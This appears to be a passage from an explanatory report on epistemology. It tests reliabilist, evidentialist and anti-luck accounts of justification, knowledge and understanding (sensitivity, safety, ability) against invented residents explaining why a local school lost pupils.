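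The condition does not help with Norman, who is completely reliable as a clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against having the power. One day he simply comes to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thought Norman was irresponsible to accept this, since he has no reason to think he has any way of knowing it. BonJour also imagined that Norman believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet on one of these beliefs, the rational choice would be the one about the Attorney General.

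Keith Lehrer described a similar case in 1990, which Sankey quotes in *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*. A surgeon secretly implants in Mr Truetemp's head a tiny device that measures the temperature and makes him think of the right figure. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. When he thinks it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer was sure that Truetemp does not know it.

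Some philosophers reject the standard BonJour used. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour's objections rest on a highly questionable idea of rationality and responsibility. Robert Fogelin pointed out that most people have never heard of the sense that tells them where their limbs are, and may believe there are only five senses, yet they aren't irresponsible to believe without looking that their legs are slightly apart.

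Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on what they think has worked. Clairvoyance resembles the methods on the bad list, so they judge that Norman is unjustified even after a philosopher has told them that he is reliable. This may explain their judgment, but if it comes only from an old list, it could be wrong.

Other reliabilists add a requirement. Jack Lyons holds that a belief formed without inference must come from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. He thinks readers assume that Norman got his power recently, perhaps from radioactive waste. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) finds earlier replies unsuccessful and appeals instead to a kind of higher-order defeat, in which the person has reason to doubt the source of a belief. Sankey suggests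 that Truetemp lacks intellectual virtue because he never practised telling the temperature, as an archer practises shooting, and isn't curious about where his thoughts come from, although the surgery caused his lack of curiosity. Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, argues that Lehrer's story leaves out so much that readers make mistaken assumptions about Truetemp.

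Among people who explain social events, the closest parallel to Norman would be a shopkeeper who always senses correctly why a street is declining but has no idea what the feeling is based on. Carla is in a much better position because she remembers her conversations with the parents and has ordinary reasons to think that people usually know why they moved house. BonJour's examples therefore do little to undermine her justification, though they show that a reliabilist has to take reliable hunches seriously.

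### The careful thinker who is deceived

Reliability may also be unnecessary for justification. In *Justification, truth, and coherence* (1983), Lehrer and Cohen argued that reliabilists assume too strong a connection between justification and truth. Stewart Cohen developed the objection in 1984, and philosophers call it the new evil demon problem, after Descartes's deceiving demon. In another possible world, a demon gives people exactly the experiences that people have here, but nothing they seem to see is real. Perception is unreliable in that world, so a simple reliabilist has to say that its inhabitants have no justified perceptual beliefs. But they reason as carefully as people here do, from the same experiences.

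A less complete deception raises the same question. Suppose Carla has a twin in a world where parents who leave always lie about why, so skilfully that nobody finds out. The twin asks the same questions as Carla, hears the same answers and draws the same conclusion. Her method almost never produces a true belief, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

Goldman had already considered a friendlier demon, who makes most wishful thinking come true. Wishful thinking would then be reliable, but few people would call it a good ground for belief. Goldman was unsure whether to accept that wishful thinking would justify beliefs in that world or to judge every process by how reliable it is in our own. The second option would also make the deceived people's perceptual beliefs justified, since perception is reliable in our world. Juan Comesaña later combined the two standards, arguing that "justified"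 can refer either to reliability in the actual world or to reliability in the believer's own. On a simple version of this view, Carla's twin is justified by the standard of our world but not by that of her own. The twin, however, could not truthfully call herself justified in either sense, because when she speaks, both standards refer to her own world, where her way of forming beliefs is unreliable.

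In 1988 Goldman distinguished strong from weak justification. A strongly justified belief comes from a process that reliably leads to the truth. A weakly justified belief comes from an unreliable process, but the believer does not think it unreliable and has no way of finding out. The deceived twin has the weak kind. Ernest Sosa objects, in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, that a person's beliefs can be weakly justified while something is badly wrong with the person. He imagines demons who choose a victim's beliefs by throwing dice. The victim believes that there is a lump of black coal in front of him while he has the experience of seeing a round, white snowball. He has no way of discovering that his beliefs come from an unreliable source, but they do not respond to his experience at all. Carla's twin does form her beliefs in response to her experience, so the notion of blamelessness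 seems to leave out what she does well.

Lyons comes closer to identifying it by pointing out that deceived people can still reason in a conditionally reliable way, since their inferences would lead to the truth if they started from true beliefs. Others say that the deceived are not justified and merely have a good excuse. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what they know. On that view, the twin has less evidence than Carla because the twin does not know what her parents' reasons were, so the two are not in the same position.

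### Which process produced the belief?

Carla's conversations with the parents happened only once, so they cannot be right most of the time. Only a repeatable type of process can be reliable, and every sequence of events belongs to many types. Goldman noticed this difficulty in 1979, and *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) made it into a systematic objection. The paper's example is a woman who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that produces her belief is an instance of using eyesight, of identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of forming a belief indoors in the daytime. These types differ in reliability, and a reliabilist has to choose which one determines whether her belief is justified.

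Suppose that a belief is justified if at least 80% of the beliefs formed in the same way are true. With invented figures, three accurate descriptions of what Carla did would produce these results:

| Description of Carla's process | Share of true beliefs | Is her belief justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking departing parents | 90% | Yes |
| Staff opinion about causes | 65% | No |
| Lay explanation of social change | 50% | No |

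Researchers could replace these figures with measurements of how accurate such judgements are, but they would still have to decide which row to use. A broad description mixes good and bad methods. If half of all staff opinions came from asking parents, which is right 90% of the time, the other half would have to be right only 40% of the time to give the overall 65%. Judging Carla by the broad figure would count her colleagues' guesses against her. But a description that is too narrow is useless. If it fits only Carla's conversations in that town in that year, the process has produced one belief, which is true, so its reliability is 100%. With descriptions this narrow, every true belief would be justified and every false one unjustified.

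Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It needs a general rule for choosing the type, since picking a type to suit each case would explain nothing. The rule has to give plausible verdicts, and the resulting theory must still be about reliability. They argued that no proposal, including the use of everyday types, had met these conditions. "Brief and hasty scanning", one of Goldman's examples, is a good way to learn that there is a tree in the garden but a bad way to learn how many leaves it has. Similarly, asking departing parents may work well for finding out whether they could afford the rent but badly for finding out whether they liked the head teacher.

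Beebe proposed a statistical approach, which starts from a broad type and divides it until no further division would change the rate of true beliefs. Staff opinions divide into those based on asking parents and the rest, because the rates differ. The 90% figure then applies to Carla unless a further division changes the rate. Dutant and Olsson, in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, object that this rule either fails to select a single type or makes reliability the same thing as truth. For example, dividing Carla's type again by whether the parents were telling the truth would push the rates towards 100% and 0%. Kampa's *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* (2017) accepts that they refuted Beebe and presents a repaired version.

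Erik Olsson prefers to ask how ordinary people describe the process. He starts from research by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in the 1970s, which found that people tend to name things at a middle level of generality. They say "dog", for instance, rather than "animal" or "labrador". In one of her studies, at least 530 of 540 responses used the same middle-level word for an object. Olsson's *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* applies this idea to ways of forming beliefs. Martin Jönsson tested it by showing people film clips of characters reaching conclusions and asking how the characters had reached them. The participants tended to choose the same verbs, and their estimates of how reliable the characters' methods were correlated with their judgements of whether the characters were justified.

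People would probably describe Carla's method as asking the parents, which would make her justified. This solution is the most practical, and the only one here with experimental support. But agreement on a word for a method does not prove that the word picks out what makes a belief justified. Participants may have rated a method as reliable because they already thought the character's belief well founded. "She asked the parents" also describes someone who asked one parent a single leading question, whereas Carla spoke to most of them.

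Lyons draws on psychology to describe the process in much finer detail, including the mental procedures that produced the belief and factors such as lighting that affect how well they work. This suits the maple tree example better than a belief built up over months of conversations. *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* (2017) proposes that the relevant type depends on how the person formed their degree of confidence. Carla became confident as one parent after another told her about their rents, so the type for her belief would be something like growing confident from repeated first-hand reports.

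Goldman himself came to doubt that anyone needs to find the one correct type. He described Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. A friend who watches her can see that she has a reliable technique without being able to specify it. That seems right, but the friend has many shots to judge from, and we have only Carla's explanation of one school's decline.

A similar question is what period to measure a process's reliability over. Jeremy Frise gives the example of weather forecasting, which has become more accurate, so a belief based on a forecast comes from a more reliable process now than it would have twenty years ago. For Ben, it would matter whether his newspaper's record was measured over the past month or the past century.

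In *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Baker-Hytch (2018) raises a deeper objection, using a belief similar to Dev's. An imaginary historian works out from chronicles, coins and a pamphlet that a king called Alberich freed a group of slaves. The evidence is excellent. If an assassin had killed Alberich first, the historian would have found different, weaker evidence and wrongly reached the same conclusion. If the type of process is "inferring the best explanation from documents and archaeology", it covers both the excellent and the weaker evidence, so both beliefs get the same status. If the type specifies the exact evidence, it could occur in so few circumstances that it makes little sense to ask how often it succeeds. Baker-Hytch concludes that no choice of type gives the right answer here, and that the same is true of most historical and scientific beliefs.

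A reliabilist could reply that the historian's reasoning consists of common steps, such as trusting a chronicler who has been accurate elsewhere, and that each step has a track record. But the strength of the historian's case depends largely on how the pieces of evidence fit together, and that combination has no track record of its own. This seems to be the most serious form of the problem for anyone explaining social events, because the evidence for them usually comes in unique combinations.

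### Evidence instead of reliability

Conee and Feldman warn against a solution that would be reliabilist in name only. Someone could say there are just two types of process, forming beliefs on adequate evidence and on inadequate evidence. The verdicts about which beliefs are justified might well be right, but only because they would depend on the quality of the evidence.

According to evidentialism, what a person is justified in believing at a given time depends entirely on the evidence they have at that time. If the evidence supports a claim, believing it is justified, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the person should suspend judgement. A belief is well founded only if the person also bases it on evidence that supports it and has no further evidence that outweighs this.

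Evidentialists have simple answers to the earlier cases, which don't require working out a success rate for a type of process. Norman and Truetemp have no evidence for what they believe, so they are not justified. Carla and her deceived twin have the same evidence, at least on the usual understanding of evidence, so they are equally justified.

Forgotten evidence is harder for evidentialists to explain. The resident who remembers why the cinema closed but not how they found out seems to have little evidence left. An evidentialist can say that a clear memory is itself evidence, but someone whose original source was worthless could have an equally clear memory. Reliabilists can distinguish these two people by how each came to hold the belief.

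Evidentialists also need to explain what makes evidence support a belief, and Goldman would not have accepted "support" as an answer, because it is one of the words he wanted to explain. Comesaña argues that evidentialists face a version of the generality problem too, because they have to say which evidence a belief is based on. He thinks any account of this raises the same difficulty, so reliabilists may use the notion of basing as freely as evidentialists do. The paper *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* argues that his solution fails and that evidentialists face no parallel problem. Even if that is correct, evidentialists still need to judge how strong a body of evidence is. Carla's evidence strongly supports the claim that rents drove out most of the families she spoke to, but it gives weaker support to the claim that rents explain the whole fall in pupils, because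 she has not looked at the number of births.

### Verdicts on the four residents

Ann's belief is unjustified on both views. A reliabilist would say so because resentment is an unreliable guide to causes, and an evidentialist because her belief is not based on evidence that supports it.

Dev is justified on both views, if he made his comparison carefully. He started from records he had good reason to trust, and he checked the main rival explanation. An evidentialist can point to these facts. A reliabilist has to add that comparing districts usually leads from true figures to true explanations, and Baker-Hytch's argument makes it hard to say how anyone would measure that.

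An evidentialist would say that Carla is justified, more firmly in her belief about why the families left than in her belief about the school as a whole. A reliabilist's verdict depends on how we describe the process by which she formed her belief. She is justified if the right description is that she asked the departing parents, as Olsson's approach suggests.

The views differ most over Ben. An evidentialist counts him as justified, for the same reason as an internalist. Goldman's 1979 theory also counts him as justified if believing a normally accurate newspaper is reliable, because Goldman included only what happens inside the believer's mind in the process. Sanford Goldberg, a reliabilist who extends the theory to what people learn from others, holds that the source must be reliable too. On his view, as on de Grefte's, Ben is not justified because the survey was invented. Reliabilists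 who agree with Goldman that Ben is justified still need not say that he knows why the school shrank, because Goldman accepted that knowledge has some further requirement.

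## Three tests for whether a true belief is lucky

Reliabilists who think Ben is justified still have to explain why he doesn't know. His newspaper may be accurate nearly all the time, but that success rate covers everything it prints, and the report with the invented survey was right about the rents only by coincidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* uses "global reliability" for the success rate of a general process and "local reliability" for features of a particular belief. Philosophers who wanted to exclude lucky truths turned to local tests, and three of the best known concern sensitivity, safety and ability.

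A good test must also permit some kinds of luck. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and learns a great deal from it. The winner was lucky to get the book but still knows what they learned. Carla was similarly lucky to have a job that brought her into contact with the departing parents, and this does not count against her.

### Sensitivity

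The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge is true belief that "tracks" the truth. On his account, a person S who truly believes p knows it if:

- S would not believe p if p were false, and
- S would believe p if p were true.

The requirement that S would believe a truth also covers circumstances slightly different from the real ones. Suppose Jones believes it is Friday whenever her colleague Johnson wears a green shirt. She may be right today, but if Johnson had put on a red shirt this morning, she would not have believed it was Friday. The other requirement is that S would not have held the belief had it been false, and philosophers now usually call a belief that meets it sensitive. To test for sensitivity, they imagine the situation most like the real one in which p is false, and ask whether S still believes p there. They call such situations possible worlds,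 and call the ones most like the real world "close".

Suppose that births had fallen sharply and rents had stayed level. Ann would still have blamed the landlords. Ben would have read the same article, because its author consulted no families. Carla would have heard other reasons from the few parents who left, and Dev would have seen the fall in births in his figures. Only Carla's and Dev's beliefs are therefore sensitive. Fred Dretske, who had proposed a similar account ten years before Nozick, applied it to learning from others. In a passage that appears in *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, he wrote that people can learn only from those "who wouldn't say it unless it were true". The parents meet this standard, but the author of Ben's article does not.

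Nozick noticed an objection to the simple version of his test. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits her. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, so she would still believe it. Yet she plainly knows that he is well, because she is looking at him. Nozick responded by holding the method fixed. The grandmother formed her belief by looking, and if she had looked at her grandson when he was ill, she would not have thought him well. Carla's case needs the same allowance. If births had been the cause and no parents had come to her office, Ann might have persuaded her at the bus stop. This does not matter, because the test concerns what Carla would have concluded from asking parents.

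It is hard to add the method to the test in a way that suits every case. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, compares two versions. Both check that the person's original method doesn't produce the belief in the closest situation where the belief is false. The first considers only situations where the person uses that method, while the second, looser version allows any method. Zhao imagines a grandmother who believes her grandson is well from looking at him, but whose eyesight is so poor that she could mistake a sick man for a healthy one. If he were ill, her family would tell her he was well. Her belief is sensitive on the looser version because she would not be relying on her eyes in that situation, although she was right only by luck.

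The stricter version gives the right result for this grandmother, but it rules out too much in other cases. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute in his block of flats and a few minutes later believes that it is in the basement. He seems to know this, but he would have believed it even if the bag had stuck on the way down. The looser version can count Ernie's belief as sensitive, because the closest situation in which the bag isn't in the basement may be one where he never dropped it. Zhao concludes that neither version handles every case.

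Ernie's knowledge is inductive, meaning that he infers something he has not observed from a pattern in what he has. Many explanations of social events are inductive too. A resident might read sound studies showing that schools in forty other towns lost pupils because of rising rents, and infer that the local school did too. If falling births had emptied this one school instead, the resident would still have believed that rents were the cause, so on the stricter version the belief is insensitive however good the studies are. Kelly Becker and Sherrilyn Roush reply that in such cases people know only that the conclusion is very likely. Zhao finds this implausible, since people usually think they know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will.

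Sensitivity also conflicts with the closure principle, which holds that if someone knows one thing and comes to believe another by competently deducing it from the first, they know the second as well. Without this principle, it is hard to see how deduction could extend anyone's knowledge. A review of the 2012 collection *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions an everyday case from Jonathan Vogel. Omar tells you that his shoes are new, so you know that they are. You infer that you do not falsely believe that Omar has new shoes. But if you did falsely believe it, you would still think that you didn't, so your conclusion is insensitive. Under the sensitivity test, Carla could likewise know that rents drove the families out without knowing that she isn't mistaken about it.

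Keith DeRose called such pairs "abominable conjunctions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with George, who by Nozick's test knows that he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't a handless victim of Descartes's deceiving demon. Nozick accepted this kind of result, which let him agree with the sceptic that nobody can rule out the demon while maintaining that people know many ordinary things. Most epistemologists thought this benefit didn't justify accepting such conjunctions. Baumann, in *Nozick's defense of closure*, argues that Nozick replaced the closure principle with a more complicated one rather than simply abandoning it. The reviewer finds it odd to call the replacement a closure principle, since it still allows abominable conjunctions.

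### Safety

In 1999 Ernest Sosa suggested reversing Nozick's condition to require that, if S were to believe p, p would be true. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A", but this does not hold for statements about what would have happened, so the two conditions differ. To test for sensitivity, we consider the nearest situation in which the belief is false, however remote that is. To test for safety, we consider situations close to the real one and check whether the person believes anything false there. *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) describes a safe belief as one that "could not have easily been false".

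The safety test avoids most of the problems with sensitivity. If the parents never had any thought of deceiving Carla, her belief that they didn't deceive her is safe, even though she would still have believed it if they had deceived her. Ernie's belief is safe too, if nothing is wrong with the chute. If there were a snag on which the bag could easily have caught, his belief would be unsafe, but then he would no longer seem to know where the bag is.

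Safety also helps to explain a puzzle about lotteries. Lottie has a ticket in a fair lottery with odds of one in ten million. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't heard the result. She correctly concludes from the odds that her ticket has lost. Most philosophers think she doesn't know this, although she would know it if she had read the winning numbers in a reliable newspaper. Yet newspapers surely misprint numbers more often than one time in ten million. Pritchard argues that what matters is how close an error is, not how probable it is. Very little would have to change for Lottie's ticket to win, whereas a good newspaper would have to go wrong in some significant way to print the wrong result. The contrast may be less clear than he suggests, because a single typing slip can cause a misprint.

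John Greco, another American philosopher, objected that safety cannot give the right answer for both Lottie and Ernie. If a safe belief has to be true in most close situations, Lottie's belief passes, since she loses in nearly all of them. If it has to be true in all of them, Ernie's seems to fail, since bags do sometimes stick. Pritchard requires truth in all close situations and replies that, in Ernie's case as people naturally imagine it, the bag sticks in none of them. The belief of the resident who relied on forty studies resembles Ernie's if births in this town were never likely to collapse, and Lottie's if the town could easily have been the exception. The resident cannot find out which from the studies alone.

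If safety considers only the belief in question, it can count a lucky belief as safe. Suppose rents had climbed so steeply for years that no small change could have stopped them from emptying the school. The rent explanation would then be true in every close situation, so nobody who believed it could easily have been wrong, not even Ann. Pritchard discusses a similar case, in which Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that displays random numbers and happens to show 156. The product could not have been anything else, so Mathema's belief could not have been false. Pritchard answers that we should consider every belief the person might have formed in the same way. The calculator could easily have shown 142, and Mathema would have believed that.

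With this correction, Ben's belief is unsafe, because whoever invented the survey could easily have blamed falling births, and he would have believed that instead. Ann's is unsafe if the same resentment could easily have led her to blame landlords for something they had not caused. Carla's is safe if the parents were not at all likely to mislead her. Dev's is safe if no other cause that would produce the same figures could easily have operated.

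The verdict on Ben is open to doubt. Suppose the survey's author was a campaigner for rent control who would never have blamed anything except rents. Then Ben could not easily have read a different explanation of the school's decline. His belief would be unsafe only if we also counted false explanations the campaigner might have written about other schools, and it is not obvious that we should.

Pritchard himself found a deeper problem. Temp learns the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. A helper hidden in the room controls the heating and, whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, makes the room match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily be false, but he doesn't know the temperature. Pritchard says that Temp's beliefs have the wrong "direction of fit", because a knower's beliefs should respond to the facts, but here the helper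 adjusts the facts to suit the beliefs. Newspaper readers would be in a similar position if the paper's owner were rich enough to make its invented stories come true.

According to Pritchard, no refinement of safety would solve this. Safety requires only that belief and fact match across close situations, however the match comes about. Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* recounts that Pritchard defended an account of knowledge based on safety alone in 2005, but later added a separate condition about the knower's abilities.

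### Ability

Sosa compares a believer to an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots skilfully, and apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. A skilful shot can be accurate without being apt, for example if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa holds that knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Gettier's Smith reasons well about Jones's Ford, but his evidence is misleading, and his belief is true only because Brown happens to be in Barcelona, which plays the same role as the second gust.

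In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, Sosa defines a competence relative to a range of propositions and a set of conditions. A person has the competence if they would mostly reach the truth and avoid error about those propositions under those conditions. Carla is competent to find out why the people she talks to have moved, at least when they have no reason to mislead her, and this explains why she is right about their reasons. Her competence does not extend to changes in the town's birth rate. Dev's competence lies in comparing records and looking for rival causes. Ann has no competence that explains why she is right.

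Ben does have a competence, since he can choose a respectable newspaper and read it. Sosa separates why a person holds a belief from why it is correct. Ben's competence helps to explain why he believes that rents emptied the school, but not why this is true, so he doesn't know it. The ability test gives this verdict whether or not the survey's author might easily have blamed something else. It would give the same verdict if the author were a campaigner who always blamed rents.

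Greco holds the related view that to say someone knows something is to give them credit for getting it right. They deserve the credit if their reliable faculties are the most salient part of the explanation of why they have a true belief.

Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, responds to these views with the case of Morris, who has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees the way to the Sears Tower. She happens to be a lifelong resident who knows the city extremely well, and she tells him the tower is two blocks east. Morris believes her and, Lackey thinks, now knows where it is. But he is right mainly because the passer-by knows Chicago, and hardly at all because of his own abilities.

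Wayne Riggs replied that Morris doesn't know, because accepting whatever a random stranger says is a terrible way to form beliefs. Lackey answered that Morris is not that credulous, since he would have ignored someone who was obviously drunk or who told him that the tower was in France. If knowledge required him to tell honest, well-informed strangers from plausible liars, few people could know the name or job of the person sitting next to them on a plane, and a pupil new to history could learn nothing from a teacher whose accuracy the pupil couldn't check.

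Greco and Sosa replied that credit can be shared. A quarterback deserves some credit for a touchdown pass even though the team made it possible, and Morris deserves some for his true belief. Lackey thinks that the theory would then count as knowledge the cases it was meant to exclude. Suppose Nolan sees a sheep beside a large rock and, next to it, a goat that the farmer has dressed as a sheep for Halloween. He believes that the field contains two sheep, and he is right, because there is another sheep behind the rock. His eyesight deserves some of the credit because he did see one of the sheep, but he doesn't know that there are two.

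Someone could object that Nolan earns full credit for half of the truth, while Morris earns partial credit for all of it. Lackey doubts that this distinction is clear, and offers another case that avoids it. Isabella is working on a long mathematical proof. Her room-mate secretly deletes a negation sign one night and inserts one elsewhere the next. Isabella still reaches a true conclusion, largely through her own ability, but only because the two changes happen to cancel out.

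Pritchard combines the safety and ability conditions, so neither has to handle every case alone. On his account, S knows p if and only if S's belief is true, safe and the product of S's abilities, to the extent that S deserves significant credit for it. Morris knows, because he needs only significant credit, not most of it, and could not easily have been misled. Temp fails the ability condition. Isabella's belief is unsafe because her room-mate could easily have made changes that did not cancel out. The account also implies that Goldman's Henry lacks knowledge, since he could easily have been looking at a fake barn, whereas Sosa accepts that Henry knows in a basic sense. The combined account gives the most plausible verdicts of any discussed here, but because it includes safety, its verdicts still depend on which situations are close.

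### Which alternatives are close?

All three tests count Ann's belief as lucky on the natural reading of her case. They count Ben's as lucky too, except that his belief passes the safety test if his misinformation could only have blamed rents. Carla and Dev do well on every test so far, but only because the alternative considered was that births had fallen while rents stayed level. The rent explanation could have been false in other ways, and the table gives the results for three of them.

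| What might have emptied the school instead | Would Ann still blame rents? | Would Ben? | Would Carla? | Would Dev? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births fell sharply and rents stayed level | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Births fell sharply, and rising rents drove out only some of the families | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| In every district, developers replaced family homes with luxury flats, which pushed up average rents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

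If a fall in births were the main reason the schools shrank, but rents also drove out some families, Carla would hear the same stories from the parents who left and draw the same conclusion. If developers were responsible, the parents would tell her that they had lost their homes, but Dev's figures would still show schools shrinking where rents had risen. Carla's belief is therefore insensitive if the mixed case is the closest alternative, and Dev's is insensitive if the developer case is. Similarly, each belief is unsafe if the situation that would have misled its holder was close.

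It is hard to say what makes one possible situation closer to the real one than another, and Nozick said very little about it. Baumann doubts that attempts to rank situations by their similarity to the real one have succeeded. He adds that Nozick's defenders and critics can each choose the ranking, or the description of the person's method, that gives the verdict they want. Reliabilists have the same difficulty in choosing a type of process.

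Safety is no easier to apply. Juan Comesaña describes a Halloween party whose host does not want Michael to find it. Judy gives every guest the same correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the host will move the party. One guest nearly comes dressed as Michael, in a costume realistic enough to fool Judy, but he chooses another costume and follows the directions to the party. Comesaña thinks the guest knew where the party was, although his belief could easily have been false. A defender of safety can reply that the situation in which he wore the Michael costume is not close in the relevant way, but then has to say which way is relevant. Timothy Williamson, who thinks knowledge requires safety, accepts that we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can tell whether their belief is safe. If so, safety cannot be part of a definition of knowledge.

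In the school case, at least, records of births and planning applications would show whether a collapse in births or widespread demolition was ever a serious prospect in the town. The residents could also make their beliefs depend less on the answer. If Carla and Dev exchanged what they had found, each would gain evidence they had lacked. In all three situations in the table, either the parents' accounts or the birth figures would have counted against the rent explanation.

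## Whether a lucky explanation can give understanding

So far this report has tested the explanation of the school's decline in the same way as a belief about a barn in a field. But someone who explains an event can also grasp how its cause brought it about, perhaps even if they found the explanation by luck. In a 2003 book, the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig imagined a woman who has read about the Comanche, a Native American people who dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth to the late nineteenth century. She correctly answers every question about their dominance from memory, without guessing. Most history books on the subject are wrong, but she happened to use accurate ones, with no reason to prefer them. Kvanvig thinks she understands the dominance of the Comanche, although on the usual theories she may not know about it because her answers are only accidentally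 true.

### Knowing a cause and grasping it

There is much less to grasp in a single fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can apparently know that it is raining while knowing very little about why. But to understand even why a coffee cup spilled, a person has to connect the spill with something else, such as a knee that jostled the table.

A person can also know what caused something without grasping how the cause produced it. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, describes a driver whose gauges have all stopped working. The mechanic blames a bad ignition switch, and the driver has excellent reason to believe this but no idea how a switch could affect the gauges. Grimm takes grasping to be the ability to answer Woodward's questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

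Ben may well have this ability. Suppose his article described young couples who could no longer pay their rent and moved to cheaper towns. Ben could then work out that a rent freeze would have kept them from leaving.

Many philosophers of science hold that understanding why something happened is just knowing its cause, so any luck that rules out the knowledge also rules out the understanding. Kvanvig disagrees. He thinks understanding requires true beliefs and a grasp of the connections, and his argument depends on the premise that how someone acquired the beliefs is irrelevant. If Ann had thought hard about how high rents empty schools, he would seem to have to accept the awkward conclusion that she understands why this school shrank, even though she believes the explanation out of resentment.

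### A bad book that is right and a good book among bad ones

Grimm replies that Kvanvig's story doesn't specify what kind of luck the reader had. She may have used a book that is unreliable but happens to be right, or a reliable book in a library full of unreliable ones.

Grimm supposes the unreliable book's author argues that the Comanche had a barter economy, that barter makes people competitive and cunning, and that these traits won them battles. The author reached this view from a single example, without controlling for anything else, and turned out to be right. Grimm thinks the author doesn't understand why the Comanche dominated the plains, and that a reader can hardly gain an understanding from the book that its author lacked. If such careless work were enough, he argues, it would be hard to see why anyone needs the methods of sociologists, economists and historians. He also thinks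 a book of invented facts that happen to be true doesn't give a reader understanding, even if the reader works out the explanation without help.

This part of the reply depends on the premise that understanding cannot come from a source that lacks it. The philosopher Kevin Morris has argued that it can. A newsreader, for instance, might read out a clear account of why a bank failed without understanding it, and a viewer might come to understand the failure. Grimm could answer that whoever wrote the script understood the failure. By contrast, nobody who worked on Ben's article had found out why the school shrank.

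Grimm thinks Kvanvig is too quick to deny that the reader of the reliable Comanche book has knowledge. He borrows a case from John Hawthorne in which six children each get a book, and only one of the books is right about the capital of Austria. In Hawthorne's experience, people asked which child knows the capital choose the one whose book said Vienna. By the same standard, the reader of the one good Comanche book has both knowledge and understanding. If she had already believed twenty other books full of lies, Grimm thinks people would be less willing to credit her with either. He concludes that knowledge and understanding go together and that understanding is a kind of knowledge.

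Hawthorne's case is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are likely to use the lightweight sense of "know" when asked about schoolchildren. But Grimm points out that people become less willing to say the child knows if a Ouija board supplied the contents of all the books, which suggests that they want more than a right answer.

### The house fire

Duncan Pritchard's position lies between those of Kvanvig and Grimm. In his example, a man, whom later writers call Nero, comes home to find his house in flames and asks someone in a firefighter's uniform what caused the fire. The person correctly blames a faulty electrical breaker box. In one version, the person is on the way to a costume party and is right by luck. In the other, she is a real firefighter, but many of the people nearby are partygoers dressed as firefighters, who would have given Nero a false answer.

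Pritchard thinks Nero does not know the cause in either version. He says Nero does understand why the house burned down if he asked the real firefighter, because he has all the true beliefs he needs and acquired them in the right way. If he asked the partygoer, he does not understand it. On this view, understanding is compatible with environmental luck but not with intervening luck.

To separate understanding from knowledge, Pritchard needs the premise that Nero lacks knowledge even when he has asked the real firefighter. Khalifa (2013) disputes this in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, arguing that Nero was lucky only in the evidence he received. If a bank robber's mask slips and a bystander recognises Jesse James, the bystander knows who the robber is, even though seeing his face was lucky. Khalifa adds that Goldman's Henry would have formed the same belief in front of a fake barn, whereas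 Nero would have formed a different belief if he had asked a partygoer.

Neither comparison is decisive. From a worse spot, the bystander would have had no belief about who the robber was, whereas Nero could easily have formed a false belief. Boyd (2020), in *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding*, thinks this difference gives good reason to count Nero's luck as the kind that prevents knowledge. Pritchard's safety test also covers other beliefs that a person might have formed in the same way, as in the broken calculator case, so it need not matter that Nero's false belief would have been a different one.

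### Ruling out rival explanations

Khalifa also doubts that Nero understands the fire, since nothing in the story suggests that he could tell a good explanation of it from a bad one. He compares two other people. Tommy can recognise real firefighters but would believe any explanation they gave him, while Mira cannot tell real firefighters from fake ones but can tell which explanations are correct, whoever offers them. Khalifa thinks that Mira clearly understands the fire and that it is at least doubtful whether Tommy does. His argument against lucky understanding has three main steps:

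- To understand why something happened, a person must have reached a true explanation through a reliable ability to evaluate explanations.
- A person whose explanation is true by environmental luck has failed to rule out a rival that could easily have been true.
- An ability that leaves such rivals standing is not reliable.

It follows that nobody understands by environmental luck. Pritchard accepts that understanding requires a reliable ability, but Morris and others do not, because they think people can understand through either kind of luck. Khalifa mostly defends the claim that a reliable evaluator rules out rival explanations. His example is Fiona, a firefighter who collects all the evidence from the embers of a house and correctly concludes that the breaker box started the fire. A grounding wire shorted at the same moment, and if it had started the fire, Fiona would have found the same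 evidence and reached the same conclusion. Her colleague Keisha realises that either fault could have been responsible, and Khalifa thinks this makes her the more reliable judge. He also observes that controlled experiments exist largely to rule out alternatives.

Khalifa allows for degrees of understanding. Students and laypeople need to tell fewer explanations apart than scientists do, and someone like Fiona may have some understanding, though less than a person who could rule out the wire. By this standard, Dev understands the school's decline better than Carla does, because he checked the birth figures.

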